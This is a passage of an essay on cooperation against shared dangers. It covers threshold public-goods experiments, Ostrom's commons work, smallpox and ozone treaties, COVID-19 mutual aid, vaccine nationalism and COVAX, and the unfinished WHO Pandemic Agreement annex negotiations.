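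Countries can also promise to contribute together. If 21 of the hundred contribute, each gets back 21 × 0.05 = 1.05 for its contribution of 1, a net gain of 0.05. Each of the other 79 gains 1.05 without contributing, so a treaty that only records such promises gives countries little reason to join.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

This arithmetic assumes that contributions simply add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out that efforts can also combine in other ways.

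| What everyone gets depends on | Example | What self-interest encourages |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all efforts | Cutting greenhouse gas emissions | Leaving the work to others |
| The weakest effort | Stamping out a disease everywhere | Matching the others, but doing no more |
| The best single effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Waiting, unless one party gains enough to act alone |

Hirshleifer imagined a low-lying island called Anarchia, where each resident builds a dyke along their own piece of the shore. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so that dyke determines how well everyone is protected. The 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot* gives his formula as X = min(xᵢ), where X is the protection everyone gets and xᵢ is what person i provides.

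A two-person version shows how this changes the incentives. Building costs each person 1, and each receives 2 if both build, for a net gain of 1. If only one builds, that person loses 1 and the other gets nothing. Neither can benefit from the other's work without building too, because a gap in one person's dyke floods both. But if each expects the other not to build, it makes sense for neither to build.

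Hirshleifer thought that disasters often come close to this case, because a community's survival may depend on each person doing their duty. He thought this explained why people behave so unselfishly in disasters. His explanation fits some rescue work well. For example, a line of people passing bricks from a collapsed house stops if one of them walks away. But most digging is a sum of efforts, so one digger more or less makes little difference. Few of the volunteers in Mexico City in 1985 can have believed that the city's survival depended on them personally.

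The island is a doubtful example because, as Brooks points out in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, a resident who distrusts a neighbour can build a dyke all the way round their own land. On a square island with two owners, protecting the whole shore takes four lengths of dyke. If the more anxious owner encloses their own half, the two end up building five. The anxious owner is safe, but cooperation would have saved them a length of dyke. A government that closes its borders because it doubts that its neighbours can contain an epidemic makes a similar choice.

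### Playing for a target

Many dangers are thought to have a threshold beyond which they suddenly become much worse. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) reports an experiment on whether the fear of crossing one makes people cooperate. Students played in anonymous groups of six. Each had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund in each of ten rounds. If the group collected €120, its members kept whatever they had left, and the fund paid for a newspaper advertisement about the climate. If it collected less, they risked losing all their remaining money, with a probability they knew from the start.

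A fair share was €2 a round, which left a player with €20 if the group succeeded. A player could instead give nothing and hope the group succeeded anyway.

| Risk of losing everything | Average result if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a risk of 10 percent the students were right to gamble, and at 50 percent gambling was as good on average as paying. Surprisingly, half the groups failed at 90 percent, when nearly everyone who gambled would lose. Greed alone does not explain this, because a player who saves a few euros at the end and causes the group to miss its target will probably lose the rest. The players had to trust each other for ten rounds, and once a group had fallen behind, somebody had to give more than a fair share for it to reach the target.

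### Unequal players

*Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) reports a version of the game played by 240 students at the University of Magdeburg, with a risk of 50 percent. A computer made the first three rounds' decisions. In some groups it contributed €2 a round on behalf of every player. In others it contributed €4 a round for three players and nothing for the other three, so when players began making their own decisions, three had €28 left and three had €40. Players in some groups could also announce, twice during the game, how much they meant to give, but these announcements weren't binding.

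| | Equal players | Unequal players |
|---|---|---|
| No pledges | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 2 of 10 |
| Pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

If all six players gave the same amount from then on, the rich would finish with €26 and the poor with €14. The poor could also expect €14 if they gave nothing, so they had no reason to accept an equal split. In the successful groups, the rich made up the difference early, and by the end both kinds of player had given about €20. In the groups that failed, the poor had given €18.17 on average and the rich €12.83. Afterwards, 90 percent of the poor but only 62 percent of the rich agreed that the rich should give more.

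With ten groups in each version, some of these differences could be chance. Even by the lenient one-sided test that Tavoni and colleagues used, chance would produce a rise as large as the one from two successes to six about one time in twelve. Small details of a game can also matter as much as what it is meant to test. Five of the equal groups without pledges succeeded, compared with one of Milinski's groups at the same level of risk, perhaps because the computer had started Tavoni's groups off with everybody paying.

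Later experiments have found poorer players more willing to contribute. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a game at 90 percent risk in which players started with €20 to €60, and those who started with less gave a larger share of their money. At that level of risk, contributing is worthwhile even for someone who has to make up for what the rich don't give. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* also reports disproportionate giving by the poor, and adds that the amounts people considered fair would not have been enough to reach the target. In *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages between players kept cooperative people giving when their group fell behind, but had no effect on determined free riders.

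### When nobody knows where the threshold is

These players knew exactly how much they had to raise, but governments do not know exactly how much warming would destroy an ice sheet, or how far a fish stock can shrink before it collapses. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the effect of this uncertainty with 400 students in groups of ten.

Each student could buy ten cheap poker chips at €0.10 each and ten expensive ones at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Before buying chips, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, neither of which was binding.

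With the threshold fixed at 150, self-interest and the common interest coincide. If nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth player's 15 chips cost €6 and save that player €15. But if the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip after the first 100 lowers the risk of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and pays each player €0.05 as before. An expensive chip is therefore worth €2 to the group but only €0.20 to the person who pays €1 for it. In the earlier notation, c = 1, B = 2 and N = 10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

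| What the players did not know | Average chips bought by the group | Players who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 98% | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 155.5 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200) | 77.2 | 18% | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 25% | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation broke down when players didn't know the threshold at which the disaster would begin, but uncertainty about how bad it would be made no difference. Players who faced an unknown threshold proposed higher targets than the others but gave about half as much. Many said afterwards that they had chosen their proposals to get other people to contribute. Players also trusted each other more when they could see that everyone had a strong reason to keep their word.

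How precisely would scientists have to locate a threshold? Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated that in their game the change should come when the range of possible thresholds is about 16 chips wide. If the range is w chips, one more chip is worth 15/w + 0.05 euros to the buyer, and this exceeds €1 only if w is below 15.8. The results came close to the prediction. When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, four groups in ten made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30 percent chance of escaping. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group escaped. (The results for the narrowest and widest cases match those of 2012 so closely that they are probably the same groups, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.)

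Barrett and Dannenberg concluded that uncertainty about the threshold is what makes climate change a prisoner's dilemma. This conclusion seems too strong. In their game, avoiding disaster costs little compared with the loss, and everyone suffers the same loss at the same moment. If a known climate threshold threatened some countries much more than others, the less threatened countries might still hold back.

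### Newer experiments

Barrett and Dannenberg's students made a single decision, whereas real negotiators meet every year and learn more as they go. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), 240 people in Western Australia played Milinski's ten-round game with a 90 percent loss. In most groups the target could be anything from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some of these groups unexpectedly learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower warning increased cooperation, and not reliably. The experiment suggests that better science can help even when it arrives late, but only if it is very precise.

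An experiment with 884 people in Sweden and the Philippines, reported in *Cooperation in the face of disaster* (Jonsson and Jonsson, 2025), seems at first to contradict this. Participants played 20 rounds in groups of four. Each received 20 units a round, and the experimenters multiplied contributions to a common pot by 1.6. Each unit contributed returned only 0.4 to the person who gave it, so the game was an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. Some groups also faced a risk of a check in every round, and if the pot then held fewer than 60 units, everybody in the group lost all they had earned so far. These groups contributed 27 percent more than groups without the risk, and their contributions rose over time while the others' fell. Contributions were higher still when the threshold could be anywhere from 50 to 70.

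The two results may be compatible because the uncertainty in the Swedish and Filipino groups was small compared with what was at stake, which put them on the safe side of Barrett and Dannenberg's line. An extra unit cost its giver 0.6 units. With a 40 percent chance of a check and 21 possible thresholds, giving it was worthwhile once the player had more than about 32 units to lose, which took roughly two rounds. Groups that had just missed the threshold gave less in the next round, possibly because they thought another check was unlikely so soon.

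However, *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews earlier studies and finds that people generally cooperate less when they do not know where a threshold is.

### What students can show about governments

Students in the Magdeburg experiment risk €40 they have been given, for an hour, and answer to no one, whereas a negotiator has to consider voters, industries and old grievances. The students also have equal power, and with only three possible contributions to choose from, they cannot bully each other as countries can. An experiment like this cannot predict what China or Brazil will do, but researchers can use it to test whether an incentive is enough to change behaviour when everything else is the same, which they cannot do with real countries.

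In real negotiations, representatives act for their countries, and experiments can reproduce this. Milinski (2015), in *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. In the version published the following year, each country elected a representative to play for it and could vote that person out between games. Players tended to elect selfish representatives, whose stubbornness forced fairer ones to make up the difference. If real voters behave the same way, games without elected representatives give too favourable an impression of negotiations.

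Barrett and Dannenberg also thought that countries might emit more in 2020 than they had pledged after the 2009 Copenhagen conference. But the UN Environment Programme reported in 2020 that the G20 countries were together on course to emit less than they had promised. This is weak evidence of cooperation, because the pandemic had cut emissions that year and many of the pledges were modest. It does suggest that governments pledge more cautiously than the students, who had no reputation to lose.

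### Ostrom and action at many levels

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom thought the simple model had misled governments. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she described villages in Switzerland, Japan, Spain and the Philippines that had shared pastures, forests or irrigation water for generations without ruining them. The users wrote their own rules, watched each other, and punished offenders lightly at first and more heavily if they persisted. In a World Bank paper, *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, Irwin draws similar lessons from experiments. People should be able to punish those who hold back while still cooperating themselves, and they need to know promptly who is contributing.

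It is easier for villagers to monitor one another than for eight billion people to do so. Ostrom argued in a paper for the same World Bank report that climate action need not wait for a single worldwide agreement. Households, cities, states and groups of countries can all act at once, because cutting emissions has local as well as global benefits. Insulation lowers heating bills, and closing a coal plant gives its neighbours cleaner air. Smaller bodies can also try different policies, and people cooperate more readily with others they have reason to trust.

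In the model, this adds a local benefit L to the contributor's share, so contributing is worthwhile when L + B/N is greater than c. In the example with 100 countries, L would have to exceed 0.95. Ostrom's approach should therefore produce the cuts whose local benefits nearly cover their cost and leave out the expensive ones. She recognised other difficulties, including free riding and "leakage", in which a factory moves to a place with weaker rules and keeps emitting. The villages she studied are also better evidence about people who depend on the same pasture for life than about countries that barely trade with each other.

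### Smallpox and the ozone layer

In 1967, when the World Health Organization (WHO) stepped up its campaign against smallpox, the disease was still killing perhaps two million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Although this was during the Cold War, the Soviet Union had proposed the campaign and donated much of the vaccine, and an American led it.

In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), Scott Barrett explains the success of smallpox eradication as a weakest-link problem. As long as one country had smallpox, every other country had to keep vaccinating. Poor countries wanted to be rid of the disease for their own sake. Rich countries wanted to stop paying for vaccination, so it made sense for them to help countries that could not eliminate it alone. According to the WHO's official history, the campaign cost about $300 million, roughly as much as rich countries had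 been spending on smallpox every year. Even so, it was usually short of money.

Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate. It had no animal hosts, its rash was easy to recognise, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine gave long protection. Polio, which often causes no symptoms, has been harder to eradicate. The campaign against it began in 1988 with a target date of 2000, but wild poliovirus was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

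Protecting the ozone layer depended on the sum of efforts, so it should have been harder. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once used in refrigerators and spray cans, damage the layer wherever they escape. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to cut their production and use, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to the treaty's trade restrictions, which barred members from trading CFCs, and some products containing them, with countries that stayed out.

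In the model with 100 countries, a country saves 0.95 by holding back, so it will join if being shut out of trade costs it more than that. But exclusion hurts a country only if most of its trading partners are members. The treaty therefore took effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's consumption, had ratified it. From then on, each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join. International rules on oil tankers work in a similar way, because shipowners have a strong reason to meet a standard that most ports require.

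Other factors besides the trade restrictions helped countries phase out CFCs. American officials calculated that the benefits to the United States would far exceed the costs even if it acted alone, so B/N was greater than c from the start for the largest consumer. Only a few companies made CFCs, substitutes were being developed, and from 1990 a fund paid poorer countries to switch. Carbon dioxide comes from almost everything people make or do, so restrictions would have to cover far more trade, and far more companies would object. The European Union has begun a limited version, under rules that took full effect in January 2026. Importers of steel, cement and a few other goods must pay for the carbon emitted in producing them, unless the producer has already paid a carbon price at home.

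### Do incentives and solidarity compete?

If people in a local emergency were as self-interested as the countries in the model, it predicts that nobody would pull a stranger out of a wrecked train, because the stranger gets nearly all the benefit. Passengers in London in 2005 did help strangers, so the model alone cannot explain the main finding of disaster sociology. The sociological account lists conditions that favour solidarity, but it does not predict how much people will contribute or whether that will be enough.

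Both forces appear in the laboratory. When the threshold was uncertain, buying no chips was in each player's self-interest, but Barrett and Dannenberg's groups bought 77 on average, most of them cheap. Their goodwill was real but rarely extended to the expensive chips. When the threshold was certain, similar students needed only enough trust to do what was already in their interest. This suggests that the two accounts are mostly complementary. Some of the conditions that help a town cooperate, such as urgent problems with obvious solutions, also improve the incentives because they let people see what their own effort achieves.

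Incentives can strengthen norms as well. In an experiment published in 2021, Aron Szekely and colleagues had people play a version of the threshold game once a day for 28 days. Each day, groups of six had to collect 300 of their 600 points or face a 60 or 90 percent risk of losing everything, according to *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms*, which reports a repeat of the experiment during COVID-19. Szekely's team found that the higher risk produced stronger norms of contributing, and that these norms held up better when the risk changed.

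Penalties can weaken a sense of obligation. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini reported in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late, more parents came late. The fine seems to have turned an obligation into a service that parents could buy. A small penalty on countries might have the same effect, but exclusion from trade is probably too costly for them to treat as a fee.

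Concern for others can even reduce the number of countries that join a treaty. Kolstad (2011) added social preferences to a model of public goods, so that its parties cared about the total benefit and about whoever had least, and found that fewer of them joined the coalition that contributed. This can happen in the earlier example, where a share of 0.05 meant that about 20 countries had to contribute together to make it worthwhile. If concern for others makes each contribution feel worth 0.10, ten are enough, and the other ninety can stay out.

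People's beliefs about each other may matter as much as their own willingness to act. In 2024, Peter Andre and colleagues reported on a survey of about 130,000 people in 125 countries. Sixty-nine percent said they would give 1 percent of their income every month to fight climate change, but respondents on average thought only 43 percent of others would. Fewer would probably give the money than said they would. In a weakest-link problem, correcting the underestimate might be enough to start people contributing. Where efforts add up, the correction could encourage people who want to do a fair share, but people who would rather not pay could conclude that enough others will.

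## COVID-19: neighbours and nations in the same crisis

In the first months of 2020 a new coronavirus spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan to nearly every country. The WHO later estimated 14.9 million more deaths than normal by the end of 2021. Households and governments faced the same danger at the same time, so the pandemic allows a comparison between their responses that a tornado or a climate conference does not. In many places neighbours organised help within days. Meanwhile, their governments competed for masks and, by the end of the year, for vaccines.

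### Mutual aid in Britain

The British response is among the best documented. In March 2020 people began putting notes through their neighbours' doors and setting up WhatsApp and Facebook groups to shop for anyone who had to stay at home. Drury and Ntontis (2022), in *Case study*, count more than 4,000 new groups that spring.

Nobody kept a membership list, so estimates of participation vary. Drury and Ntontis put the number of participants in the tens of thousands, while *What have we learned about COVID-19 volunteering in the UK?* (Mao, Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of three million. A survey in May 2020 suggested that 10 million people were volunteering in some way. Someone who once collected a prescription for a neighbour might be counted in the largest figure but not in the smallest.

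Some groups grew out of parish councils or community associations and others were new, a mixture of the extending and emergent organisations that the Disaster Research Center had seen after tornadoes. The National Health Service also asked for 250,000 volunteers and got 750,000 within four days. By mid-April it had given them fewer than 20,000 tasks, according to a newspaper report that Mao and colleagues cite. As in Oklahoma City, too many helpers had converged, but this time they were waiting at home instead of blocking the road.

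Mao and colleagues reviewed 27 sources from the first ten months of 2020 and found that volunteers were mostly women, middle-class, well educated and of working age. In the largest survey, of 31,890 people, those with higher incomes were more likely to volunteer, but so were people with a physical or mental health condition. Many volunteers had time because the government's furlough scheme paid their wages while they could not work. *Rehearsing post‐Covid‐19 citizenship* reports that volunteer groups were more common in older, happier and wealthier areas. But a survey of 539 people in Bristol found few differences between the support people gave in poor and better-off areas. Counts of groups may miss streets where people already shopped for each other and saw no need to form a named group. The evidence is also rather thin, since most of the 27 sources were reports and blog posts, and Mao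 and colleagues rated only five as high quality.

Covid mutual aid groups faded quickly. Drury, Fernandes-Jesus and colleagues (2022) report in *How can Covid mutual aid groups be sustained over time?* that activity in Facebook groups fell by as much as 75 percent between March and June 2020 and hardly recovered when a second wave came in the autumn. Requests for help fell in much the same way as offers, so part of the decline may reflect less need. Volunteers were also tired, and some worried about infecting the people they visited. In York, residents who had been flooded still needed help 15 months later, long after their community group had declined, so this pattern can also occur without a pandemic.

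Despite the decline, about 40 percent of the groups had kept going, according to 2022 research reported by *Big Issue*, a British magazine. In *More Than a COVID-19 Response*, Fernandes-Jesus, Mao and colleagues (2021) interviewed 32 organisers about how they kept volunteers. The organisers mentioned regular meetings, limits on workloads and good relations with charities and councils. A separate survey of 600 participants found that people whose groups had allies like these were more likely to intend to keep volunteering, especially if they were new to this kind of work. But the interviews include hardly anything about groups that had collapsed, which may also have held regular meetings.

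### Staying at home and stocking up

On 12 March 2020 England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, warned that people would tire of restrictions if they began too early. More than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking for the evidence. Whitty's concern resembled the old belief that the public cannot cope with a warning, but people mostly did better than officials had feared.

Many people stayed at home without waiting for an order. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare visits to American businesses across boundaries between places with different rules. Visits fell by 60 percentage points overall, and legal restrictions explained only 7 of those points. They attributed the rest to people's own choices, which seemed to follow from fear of infection. Staying at home shows that people took the danger seriously, but it is weaker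 evidence of solidarity than shopping for a stranger, because it also protected the person staying at home.

Mao and colleagues report high adherence in Britain to most of the measures except self-isolation, which required people who might be infectious to stay indoors for 10 to 14 days. Surveys consistently found that fewer than half did so for the full time, with some finding as few as 18 percent. Shopping was one of the main reasons people went out, and losing pay was another difficulty. The government offered £500 to people on low incomes, but only about one worker in eight was eligible, and it turned down two thirds of applicants. People kept best to the rules that were least burdensome. Anna Petherick and colleagues found a similar pattern in surveys from 14 countries. Between March and December 2020, physical distancing slipped a little, while mask-wearing, which is easier, became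 more common.

In March 2020 British supermarkets ran out of toilet paper, pasta and flour, and reporters described this as panic buying. Martin O'Connell, Áureo de Paula and Kate Smith of the Institute for Fiscal Studies checked records of individual households' purchases. Demand for goods that keep well did jump in the days before lockdown, but mainly because more households than usual bought them. The average amount each household took home per trip increased only slightly.

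If a quarter of a shop's customers normally buy one packet of pasta a week, and one week half of all customers do, the shop needs twice as much pasta, although nobody has bought more than one packet. Supermarkets keep little spare stock, so the shelves empty, and people who see empty shelves have good reason to buy next time. Each decision is sensible, particularly for a family about to eat every meal at home. But the result was unfair, because richer households increased their purchases most, and people who could not afford to shop ahead were more likely to find nothing left.

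### Solidarity and trust through 2020 and 2021

As the pandemic went on, people kept helping one another but felt less united. Drury and colleagues cite the World Happiness Report, which found that donations, volunteering and helping strangers all increased in both 2020 and 2021. But in Great Britain, the share of adults who expected the country to be united after the pandemic fell from 57 percent in late April 2020 to 28 percent in late June, according to the Office for National Statistics.

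The Pew Research Center asked people in rich countries whether the pandemic had left their society more united or more divided. In the summer of 2020 the typical country was almost evenly split, with 46 percent saying more united and 48 percent more divided. By the spring of 2021, in a slightly larger group of countries, 34 percent said more united and 61 percent more divided. In the United States the share who said more divided rose from 77 to 88 percent, while most people in Singapore thought their society was more united.

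Trust in governments followed a similar course. In 11 countries surveyed by the public relations firm Edelman, it rose by 11 percentage points between January and May 2020 and lost most of that gain by the following January. Particular events could speed up the decline. On 22 May 2020 newspapers reported that Dominic Cummings, the British prime minister's chief adviser, had driven 260 miles to his family's property during lockdown. Daisy Fancourt, Andrew Steptoe and Liam Wright, who were already surveying tens of thousands of people, found that confidence in the government then dropped in England, while confidence in the Scottish and Welsh governments did not fall in the same way. This is better evidence than most that leaders' conduct affects trust, because people in all three places faced the same disease and similar rules.

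Americans divided along party lines almost from the start. Pew found in late March 2020 that 78 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans saw the outbreak as a major threat to public health. By July the figures were 85 and 46 percent. According to Tierney, refusing to follow health guidance became a test of loyalty to President Donald Trump. That autumn authorities arrested 13 men over a plot to kidnap the governor of Michigan, who had imposed strict rules. Tierney also cites studies in Ohio and Florida that found more excess deaths among registered Republicans than among Democrats once vaccines were available.

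### Competing for masks

While volunteers were delivering groceries, governments were limiting what could leave their countries. Germany and France restricted exports of protective equipment in the first days of March 2020. Italy, then the worst-hit country in Europe, had asked its EU partners for masks, and its ambassador complained that none had sent any through the EU's emergency system. By late April the World Trade Organization counted 80 countries and customs territories with new export restrictions.

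A government that bans mask exports can protect its own nurses first, as most voters would expect. But many countries import some medical supplies and export others, so a country that bans exports invites others to withhold supplies it needs. Fairly soon, the EU replaced national bans with a common system of export permits, and German hospitals treated patients from Italy and France.

Scientists cooperated earlier than governments did. On 11 January 2020 a team led by Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai published the genetic sequence of the virus, with the help of a colleague in Australia. Companies could start designing vaccines within days, before most countries had found a case. However, scientists still have a sequence after they share it, whereas a mask can protect only one person.

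### Vaccines and COVAX

A dose of vaccine can also serve only one person. Anthony So and Joshua Woo calculated that by mid-November 2020 governments had reserved about 7.5 billion doses, just over half of them for rich countries with 14 percent of the world's population. Canada had ordered enough to vaccinate its people several times over. On 18 January 2021 the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that at least 49 richer countries had administered 39 million doses, while one of the poorest countries had administered 25 doses.

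Rich countries' vaccine buying resembles competition for lifeboat seats more than free riding, since these countries paid a great deal. They ordered several vaccines because nobody knew which would work, and their money helped to build factories and run trials that eventually benefited everyone. This is a reasonable defence of ordering early, but a less convincing defence of keeping the surplus once the vaccines had succeeded.

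COVAX was the main attempt to share doses more evenly. The WHO ran it with the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations and Gavi, a vaccine fund for poorer countries. Countries were to pool their money and order from many manufacturers. Each would receive doses in proportion to its population until it could cover 20 percent of its people. Richer members would pay for their own doses, and donors would pay for those going to 92 poorer countries.

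| | Doses |
|---|---|
| Target for the end of 2021 | 2 billion |
| COVAX's own forecast for 2021, made that September | 1.4 billion |
| Delivered by mid-January 2022 | 1 billion |
| Delivered by the end of 2023, when COVAX closed | Nearly 2 billion |

COVAX depended on rich countries buying vaccines through its pool, but most of them also signed their own contracts, often before COVAX had the money to order. COVAX also relied heavily on one manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India. In the spring of 2021 a huge wave of infections hit India, and the government largely stopped vaccine exports for months. Donated doses began to arrive in quantity later that year, many of them close to expiry. In December 2021 alone, poorer countries turned down more than 100 million doses, mostly for that reason. Some also lacked staff and refrigerators, or had people who did not want the vaccine, so having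 enough doses would not have guaranteed full coverage.

By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a vaccine dose. Oliver Watson and colleagues estimated with a mathematical model that, if every low-income country had reached the 20 percent vaccination goal, vaccines would have saved about 45 percent more lives there in their first year. COVAX was a large programme that arrived late, but Gavi estimates that it prevented at least 2.7 million deaths in poorer countries by the time it closed.

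### Was the pandemic a fair test?

Tierney thinks disaster researchers would have expected much of what happened. People helped each other on a large scale and mostly followed safety advice. Many then became indignant with the institutions that were supposed to protect them, because of what William Freudenburg had called "recreancy", the failure of experts or organisations to carry out responsibilities the public has entrusted to them. By the summer of 2021, only 32 percent of Americans in a Gallup poll agreed that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal health agency, had communicated a clear plan. Older people, poorer people and ethnic minorities suffered most, as they usually do in disasters.

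She was surprised by how far false information spread and how many people accepted only facts that suited their political views. Advice on warnings assumes that officials want people to believe the same accurate message, but the American president was contradicting his own experts. She was pleasantly surprised that much of the more than $5 trillion the US government spent on the pandemic reduced poverty, since ordinary disaster aid tends to favour people who are already better off. The loans to small businesses were an exception, as nearly three quarters of that money went to the richest fifth of households.

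A critic could reply that COVID-19 is a poor test of what sociologists found after tornadoes. People in Judsonia could see the damage and work beside each other for a few days. In 2020 governments told people to keep apart, and the emergency lasted two years. Even if neighbours became less helpful during the pandemic, the earlier findings could still be right about tornadoes. Matthewman and Uekusa raise the same difficulty in discussing toxic spills, where people cannot sense the danger and never know when it is over.

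Drury and colleagues nevertheless count the pandemic as a kind of disaster, because it posed a collective threat of death and required urgent action. That seems right for the spring of 2020. Distancing also makes the help of those months more impressive, because volunteers found ways to cooperate without the gatherings that normally draw people in. The pandemic's long duration is a harder objection to dismiss, but it also makes the case useful. Sociologists had mostly seen solidarity and the emergency end together, but here solidarity weakened while the emergency continued. Distancing explains none of the governments' behaviour, since they deal with each other at a distance anyway.

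### The seven conditions a year apart

The table applies Dynes and Quarantelli's seven conditions to Britain in March 2020, when the first lockdown began, and in March 2021, near the end of the third. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Condition | March 2020 | March 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The danger comes from outside | Mostly | Partly |
| People can see and identify the danger | Partly | Yes |
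| People agree on priorities | Yes | Partly |
| Problems are urgent and solutions fairly obvious | Urgent, with one crude solution | Yes |
| Attention shifts to the present | Yes | No |
| Social distinctions weaken | Slightly | No |
| People identify more strongly with the community | Yes | Much less |

At first people saw the virus as something that had come from abroad, which also led to abuse of people who looked Chinese. A year later they were more likely to blame neighbours who broke the rules, or the government. Agreement on priorities weakened too. In March 2020 nearly everyone accepted that saving lives came first, but on 1 December 55 Conservative MPs voted against their own government's new restrictions, mainly because of the harm to businesses and liberty.

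The largest change was probably that people stopped focusing on the present. In the first weeks they cancelled their plans, but by 2021 their ordinary worries had returned.

Social distinctions had weakened less than many people believed. The prime minister went into intensive care in April 2020, which encouraged the idea that the virus could strike anyone. The death rate in the poorest parts of England was already more than twice the rate in the richest, but the official figures did not come out until 1 May. Community feeling was more visible. For ten Thursdays that spring, people stood at their doors and applauded health workers. When the organiser tried to revive the applause in January 2021, few people took part, and she received abuse online.

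Two of the conditions, a visible danger and an obvious solution, had improved. In March 2020 the government stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospitals, so people with a cough often could not find out whether they had the virus. A year later people were taking more than a million tests a day, most of them rapid tests done in schools, workplaces and homes. Vaccines were also a much better solution than staying indoors, and by the end of March 2021 more than 30 million people had received a first dose. In an ordinary disaster the conditions tend to fade together. Here these two improved and the unity of the previous spring was still lost, which suggests that they matter less than attention to the present and a feeling of shared fate. A single case cannot settle the question, because many other things had changed in Britain by then, including trust in the government.

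Between countries, several of the conditions hardly applied even in March 2020. Every government put its own citizens first, and few people felt the world was a community in the way their street was. Trump blamed China for the virus, and in April 2020 he suspended American payments to the WHO, accusing it of helping China hide the outbreak.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In December 2021, governments began negotiating a treaty to avoid repeating these failures. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's decision-making body, adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement by consensus on 20 May 2025. A committee had approved it the day before by 124 votes to none, with 11 abstentions, according to CIDRAP's *World Health Assembly adopts Pandemic Agreement, ups funding for WHO*. The United States, which was leaving the WHO, took no part. UN Geneva (2025) reports that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.,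 told the assembly in a video that the agreement would "lock in all of the dysfunction" of the WHO's pandemic response.

The World Health Assembly left the hardest question in its pandemic agreement for an annex. Vaccine makers need samples and genetic sequences of a new pathogen, and the country that supplies them, which may be poor, wants to be sure of getting some of the vaccine. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because it expected companies to use them for vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2021, after scientists in southern Africa quickly reported the Omicron variant, dozens of countries banned flights from the region.

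Under the agreement, manufacturers that join the new system would give the WHO rapid access to vaccines, tests and treatments, "targeting 20%" of their output as it is produced, according to PAHO (2025), the WHO's regional office for the Americas. At least half would be donated and the rest offered at affordable prices. Twenty percent is far less than the poorer countries' share of the world's population, but it would reach the WHO while a pandemic was still spreading, unlike most of COVAX's doses.

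Negotiators missed the May 2026 deadline for finishing the annex. The main dispute is over whether companies must sign a binding contract before they receive a pathogen or its sequence. In *WHA79*, Rodrigues and Ramakrishnan (2026), writing for the advocacy group Third World Network, blame developed countries for refusing to require this. Cullinan (2026), in *As Pandemic Talks Resume, EU Diplomat Sharply Criticises ‘Ideological Polarisation’*, reports that an EU negotiator, Americo Zampetti, instead blamed ideological polarisation over access to pathogens.

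African countries have proposed that samples and data stay with each country or region. A company would have to accept an access agreement with the country or region concerned and sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, quotes Algeria's objection to "access by design and benefit by convenience". Some negotiators answer that companies can get the sequences anyway. Zhang's team published the first one openly in 2020, and any rule that delayed such a step could lead to deaths. Pakistan replied that finding a sequence somewhere is different from lawful and traceable access, and that countries will share faster when they can see what they get in return.

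Each side has something the other needs, which should make a bargain easier than in climate negotiations. But the poorer countries would hand over a pathogen at the start of an outbreak and receive vaccines months later, and COVAX gave them little reason to trust promises. A contract signed in advance would partly replace that trust, though companies may be reluctant to sign if they can get a pathogen's genetic sequence without doing so.

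The ninth round of talks on the annex to the WHO pandemic agreement ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. The negotiators reported "significant progress", according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They planned three more rounds, in January, February and March, and aim to have the annex ready for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the assembly adopts the annex, and the agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect.

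## Planning the response to a technological catastrophe

While the pandemic talks continue, each government has to decide what it would do at home in a disaster. Sociologists have advised on this for more than half a century. Most of their advice concerns floods and tornadoes, but officials now also have to plan for radiation leaks, new diseases and perhaps failures of artificial intelligence.

### Plans that fit people

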